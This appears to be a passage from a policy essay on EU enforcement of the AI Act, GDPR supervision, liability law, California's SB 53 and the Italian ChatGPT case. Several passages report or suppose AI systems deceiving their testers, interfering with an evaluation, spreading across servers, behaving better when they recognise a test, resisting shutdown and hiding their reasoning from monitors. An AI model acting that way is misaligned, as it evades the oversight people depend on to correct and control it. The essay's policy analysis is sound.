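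Two days later, in Dublin, Virkkunen named two further topics, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Commissioner more fully, as saying that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control". According to Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had judged them insufficient.

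In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

That last question is about more than the incidents. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes down before it acts. If a model can solve hard problems without writing its reasoning down, it may also be able to plan something harmful without writing the plan down. The Code of Practice assumes that developers can monitor their models after release, so a frank answer might be that one of the main safeguards is getting weaker. The Act does not specify what the Office should do in that case.

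Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open this month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to those people, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

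As of 6 December 2026, the Commission has not announced a fine, a required safety measure or a formal finding against any model developer. Four months is too short to call that a failure. The Commission opened its first formal case under the DSA, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined X €120 million two years later. But developers can release new models every few months, so a two-year case could end after people have stopped using the model it concerns.

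### One regulator instead of 27

Under the GDPR, by contrast, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads cross-border cases. For Google, Meta, TikTok and OpenAI, that country is Ireland. The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other national authorities, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles any dispute. This spares companies 27 separate investigations, but it makes one small country, whose economy depends heavily on these companies, mainly responsible for supervising them.

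The results have often been slow. Max Schrems, an Austrian campaigner, complained in 2013 about Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States. Ireland fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion in May 2023. Its draft decision had contained no fine, and it imposed one only after the EDPB told it to. The delay was only partly Ireland's fault, since the dispute went to the EU's Court of Justice twice. A more ordinary case, about TikTok's transfers of data to China, began in September 2021 and ended with a €530 million fine in May 2025.

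The authorities also disagree with each other. When the EDPB ordered the Irish authority to investigate more of Meta's practices, the Irish authority sued the board. In January 2025, the EU's General Court ruled that the board may give such orders. A new regulation will set deadlines for cross-border cases, usually 12 to 15 months, but it will apply only from April 2027.

The AI Act avoids much of this for general-purpose models. A developer cannot choose a lenient supervisor by moving its office from Paris to Dublin, and the AI Office does not have to agree on a draft with 26 other authorities. Its officials can compare the safety reports of all the leading developers, which makes it easier to notice if one tests much less than its rivals.

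Even with central supervision, investigations are difficult. The Commission must gather technical evidence from companies with more lawyers and engineers than it has, respect their right to a defence, and win any appeal. The AI Office also lacks the independence that the Charter and the GDPR require of data-protection authorities. It is part of the Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. After the fine against X, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former Commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country. The prospect of a similar ban might deter a future commissioner from withdrawing an American model from the market.

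With a single regulator, nobody else can step in if it does nothing. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, acting alone, blocked ChatGPT for about a month. It can still act if a model misuses personal data, but no national authority can use the AI Act to restrict a model for deceiving its testers. Even for a chatbot under the Office's exclusive supervision, a national authority can only send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Four months is reasonable for a labelling dispute but far too long when an agent is spreading from server to server.

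### Thirty-six people

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan. If the safety chapter applies to 5–15 companies, as its drafters expected, that is about two to seven people per company. A team of that size can read reports carefully and ask good questions, but it would struggle to test several new models at once. If hundreds of models pass the computing threshold, most will receive little attention.

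The Office can hire outside experts and call on the panel, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The AI Omnibus requires it to have "adequate resources", and a recital calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But neither changes the EU's budget procedure, so neither guarantees any money. Lawmakers also gave the Office more to do, including responsibility for outside checks of some high-risk systems. In cases about AI systems, it can recover its costs from a company that broke the rules, but only after it has won.

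With so few people, the Office has to rely largely on what developers tell it. Three non-profits (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) criticised this in the autumn in an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of government. They wrote it with two members of the European Parliament, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other researchers. According to Uuk's summary, the group asks the EU to follow its information requests with every further step the Act allows, up to fines and removal from the market. The group also wants the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing use and test results, and supports a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

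The request for verification is the strongest of these. A developer that underestimates its model's abilities will write an honest report that is wrong, and officials who only read the report will repeat the mistake. The letter's call for the full range of sanctions is harder to assess before the Commission has established what happened. The letter says that AI systems attacked European IT systems, but in November the Commission was still asking the two companies where the incidents had affected the EU.

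The Commission answers such criticism by saying that enforcement has started and that it will take "all necessary steps". It can also point out that it is right to begin with requests for information, since a court would overturn a fine imposed without evidence. That defence will weaken if the replies are inadequate and the Commission merely asks again.

Unreleased models are the hardest to check. The Office should learn about a large model while it is still in training, but it may not receive the full safety report until around the time of release, and lawyers disagree about whether officials can demand access before then. A developer that wants to sell its model in Europe still has a good reason to cooperate. One that keeps its best model for its own research in California has less to fear, because the Commission cannot withdraw a model from the European market if it was never released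 there.

### The missing liability law

Fines go to the EU's budget, so the shoe shop that lost its database gets none of the money. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to sue. Victims normally have to prove that a company was at fault and that its fault caused the harm, which is difficult when nobody outside the company can see how its AI works. The proposal would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If a victim showed that the company had broken a relevant duty, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

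In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, a German conservative who led the European Parliament's work on the directive, objected that only the largest technology companies would benefit from the resulting legal uncertainty. Opponents of the directive replied that the EU had just revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI.

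The revised directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It helps victims a good deal, because they do not have to prove fault, and courts can order disclosure and presume a defect in technically complex cases. But only people, not companies, can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use solely for work, or the loss of data they do not use for work at all. The shoe shop could not use it to recover the cost of its database, and Hugging Face could not use it after the break-in. A job applicant rejected by a biased program would usually have no claim either, because the directive does not list discrimination as a harm.

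The withdrawn proposal covered any kind of victim and any harm that national law compensates, so it could have helped in all three cases. It would have helped the shoe shop least, because the duty to disclose evidence applied only to high-risk systems. For other systems, the court would have presumed a causal link only if proving one was excessively difficult. The proposal predates ChatGPT and, like the rest of the Commission's early work on AI, relied on the high-risk list.

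Some people therefore want a different law rather than the old one back. In April 2025 the consumer organisation BEUC and other civil-society groups asked the Commission to start work on new liability rules. That July, the law professor Andrea Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI in a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system causes even if it did nothing wrong. This would suit autonomous agents, because a victim would not have to show that anyone could have predicted what the agent did. But small developers would have to buy expensive insurance, and no insurer or company could pay for the worst accidents people fear from AI.

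Better liability rules would also help the AI Office. A victim's lawyers have a strong motive to find out what a developer knew, and a court can make the developer hand over internal documents that 36 officials might never think to request.

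## How much of the gap comes from data-protection thinking?

The AI Act's high-risk rules cover biased recruitment software thoroughly but barely address an agent that resists being switched off. One explanation is that European lawmakers had spent years working on privacy. The strong version of this claim is that they thought about AI in the GDPR's terms and so missed any risk without a data subject. The weak version is that the GDPR left them with habits, experts and templates that drew attention to some risks and away from others.

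Data-protection thinking does not explain the whole gap, because lawmakers did not miss these risks. Delvaux put the survival of humanity into a draft resolution in 2016, and the Commission's experts were still arguing about artificial general intelligence at their last meeting in 2019, but others took the subject out. The high-risk rules also cover lifts and surgical robots, which can injure people without holding any data about them.

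The weak form is better supported. Seven of the eight areas in Annex III mainly concern the treatment of identifiable people, and the fundamental rights impact assessment refers to its GDPR counterpart. The part about experts is less convincing because the Commission's expert group reportedly had no academic specialist in data protection, and the Commission's digital department drafted the AI Act, while its justice department drafted the GDPR.

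A resemblance also doesn't prove influence. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software, although it had no GDPR to imitate. Lawmakers anywhere might have started with hiring, credit and policing, because those uses had already caused scandals.

### Other explanations

Each rival explanation predicts something different about the record.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
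|---|---|
| Data-protection habits | The AI Act has the same blind spots as the GDPR |
| Limits of EU treaty powers | Other EU laws with the same legal basis cannot reach such risks either |
| The product-safety template | The same gaps appear in EU laws on ordinary products |
| The state of AI in 2018–2021 | The law changes once the technology does |
| A considered judgment that long-term risks were speculative | Lawmakers or their advisers discussed the risks and set them aside |
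| Industry pressure | Companies fought the passages that disappeared |

As an explanation, the state of AI does well on this test. Between 2021 and 2025 the EU kept its treaties, the GDPR and its template for product laws, while AI became much more capable. During that time the EU added rules on systemic risk, and then a code under which developers must assess loss of control. Wolff and colleagues take the speed of the change after ChatGPT as a sign of how undecided regulators were about AI's risks. Such indecision is hard to reconcile with a fixed view inherited from privacy law.

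The comparison is imperfect because 2023 also brought safety summits and open letters, and because independent experts drafted the code. But if the GDPR had been the main obstacle, it should have blocked these changes too. Instead, the drafters removed discrimination from the code's list of named risks and kept loss of control.

Considered judgment best explains the 2019 deletions, since many members of the expert group found the AGI scenarios unrealistic. But this explanation overlaps with the weak form. The two academics who reportedly threatened to leave over the passage worked on AI ethics, and people who spend their careers on present harms may be quicker to call distant ones speculative.

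Industry pressure explains less about 2019 than about 2022 and 2023, when companies could oppose draft duties for their models. It may well have weakened those duties, but it can't explain why the Commission's earlier proposal contained none.

Some gaps, such as those on internal use and near misses, remained after the technology changed. Data-protection law is an unlikely source of either, because the GDPR applies to data that a company uses internally, from the moment it collects them, and its rules on breaches already cover many near misses.

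Treaty limits don't fully explain the gap on internal use either. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, has the same single-market legal basis as most of the AI Act. Under REACH, a company that makes a tonne or more of a substance a year must generally register it, even if it never sells any. The product-safety template explains the gap better, because it focuses on market launch.

Data-protection thinking therefore explains a limited part of the gap. It probably helped shape the list of high-risk uses and the Act's description of harm, which is one reason an agent that can erase a company's servers may escape the high-risk rules. It does much less to explain when the duties begin or why the Act relies so heavily on tests.

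### California starts later

In September 2025 California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour by the model, such as evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

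Even if nobody is hurt, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that interfered with OpenAI's evaluation in July might fit that description, though OpenAI could dispute that they showed a materially higher risk.

SB 53 is weak evidence that lawmakers see the dangers more clearly without the GDPR. California passed it despite having a broad privacy law of its own, enacted in June 2018, a month after the GDPR began to apply. Its lawmakers also started later than the EU's. By 2025 they had seen capable agents, had watched the governor veto a stricter bill in 2024, and could read the EU's Code of Practice, which came out two months before they passed SB 53. It is fairer to compare SB 53 with that code, with which it has a good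 deal in common, than with the Commission's 2021 proposal.

SB 53 and the AI Act differ most clearly on internal use. An American state can legislate directly for public safety and doesn't have to present its law as a measure for the single market. The contrast therefore suggests that this gap comes more from the EU's market-based model than from the GDPR. SB 53 is also weaker in some respects, since it caps fines at $1 million per violation and gives the state no power to withdraw a model.

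### Rights without products, and the GDPR without an AI act

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention requires governments to make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life. It does not use CE marks or conformity assessments.

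Like the AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention largely exempts research and development. But the exemption ends if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so the convention might cover an accident during a test. This supports the view that the gap in EU rules before a system's release comes more from product law than from rights law.

On the other hand, the convention does not mention models that deceive their developers or escape their control. Negotiators finished it more than a year after ChatGPT appeared, so the state of the technology can't excuse the omission. This is some of the better evidence for the weak form, because an approach built on rights alone overlooked these risks while governments were discussing them elsewhere. However, it is evidence about rights thinking in general rather than data-protection thinking in particular, and the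 Council of Europe exists to protect human rights.

The UK kept the GDPR nearly unchanged when it left the EU, and has no general AI act. But in 2023 its government hosted the Bletchley summit and founded an institute to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. GDPR-style law evidently did not stop British officials from taking loss of control seriously. They acted through research and voluntary testing, though, so this is only weak evidence of what they would have put in a statute.

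Regulators can also reach different results under the same privacy rules. Arnal (2025) writes in *AI at Risk in the EU* that the British authority quickly accepted Meta's legal ground for training AI on its users' public posts, while the EU's authorities took months to agree on general guidance. Arnal finds 46 potentially different interpretations of the GDPR, counting those of Germany's regional authorities and the authorities of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

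### Italy stops ChatGPT

Data-protection law gave Europe a way to act against an AI company before the AI Act existed. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of personal data for the service in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). The Garante could act because OpenAI was using people's data, without having to decide whether ChatGPT was high-risk.

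The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used the data of users and non-users, and choose a different legal ground for training on users' data. It had to let people object, and have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. It also had to check users' ages and pay for an information campaign.

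It made several of these changes within weeks, and ChatGPT returned. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says such interventions led to real changes elsewhere too. In 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its AI training on European users' posts for almost a year. That same year, it went to court before X agreed to stop using European users' posts to train its chatbot Grok.

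None of the Garante's conditions concerned ChatGPT's capabilities. If testers had found that it could help someone attack a power station, or that it behaved better when it recognised a test, the Garante would have had no obvious reason to intervene under the GDPR.

### How the case ended

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million after finding, among other things, that the company had trained its models without first identifying a legal ground, had failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach, and lacked proper age checks. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it.

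OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base. The Garante sent the Irish authority its files on continuing infringements but kept those on infringements it considered complete, such as the failure to report the breach.

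The court held that the whole case should have gone to the Irish regulator, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision. It relied on a 2019 opinion in which the EDPB wrote that the problem of a company moving its base during a case arises "mainly" with continuing infringements. The Garante took this to mean that completed infringements stay with the original authority. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

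In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga find the court's reasoning unpersuasive. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), they warn that Ireland may lack power over conduct from before OpenAI had a base there, in which case nobody could judge ChatGPT's launch. They also think other companies could do the same, launching first and choosing a regulator later. In June the Garante could still appeal.

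The emergency order achieved more than the fine because it changed the product while the problem was new. The fine came 20 months after the breach, and a court then overturned it.

### When a model holds no personal data

The Irish authority's dispute with Meta also led to the first common European guidance on AI models, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A company that trains a model on personal data can often claim a legitimate interest in doing so. It must show that the interest is lawful and specific, that it needs the data, and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest.

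The opinion also deals with whether the finished model still contains personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set or obtain it by asking the model questions. Authorities must consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to running the model unless doing so involved personal data, such as a medical history that a user types in. This limit makes sense for privacy, because the model no longer holds anyone's personal data. But anonymising a model does not stop it from deceiving its testers, so that danger could remain after the GDPR stopped applying.

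### The proposal to go back to data

Some people think the EU has regulated AI models too much and the power that comes from data too little. Czarnocki (2025) argues this in *Reforming the EU's GDPR and AI Act*, written for the Martens Centre, the think tank of the centre-right European People's Party. In this view, the main danger is "data power", the ability to profile and manipulate people by controlling data, AI systems and online platforms together. For example, a social network might learn what makes someone angry and show them more of it because angry people stay longer.

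Czarnocki would rebuild the GDPR around a duty of loyalty. Anyone who uses personal data would have to act in the best interests of the people affected, much as a lawyer must for a client, and the duty would get stricter as a company's power grew. The EU could then repeal the AI Act's chapters on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, while keeping the transparency rules and extending the bans. Start-ups would spend less time and money on compliance.

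The duty of loyalty is attractive because it would replace some of the consent forms that few people read, and it would protect people affected by a company's profiling even if their own data are not in its database. The complaint about costs is also reasonable for small companies that build high-risk systems.

The argument for repeal is much weaker, because it depends on Czarnocki's premise that all AI research and development involves personal data. A protein model such as ESM3 learns from data about proteins, not people, and a cloud agent that deletes a list of shoes in stock misuses no one's personal data. Even if the duty were owed to the general public, as Czarnocki could reply, a company would still take it on only by processing data. The proposal also contains no tests for deception and no duty to report a model's escape.

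Repeal would mean relying more on the GDPR, which is already hard to apply to generative AI. G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, describes a complaint that ChatGPT falsely accused a Norwegian man of murdering two of his children. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but developers cannot reliably prevent such false claims or correct them all afterwards. A broad duty of loyalty might be more flexible, but G'sell doubts that broad principles work well when the technology changes this fast.

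Repealing the chapter on general-purpose models would not help many start-ups either, because its heaviest duties mostly apply to models that few small companies could afford to train. The largest developers would benefit most, and Czarnocki wants stricter rules for companies with that much power.
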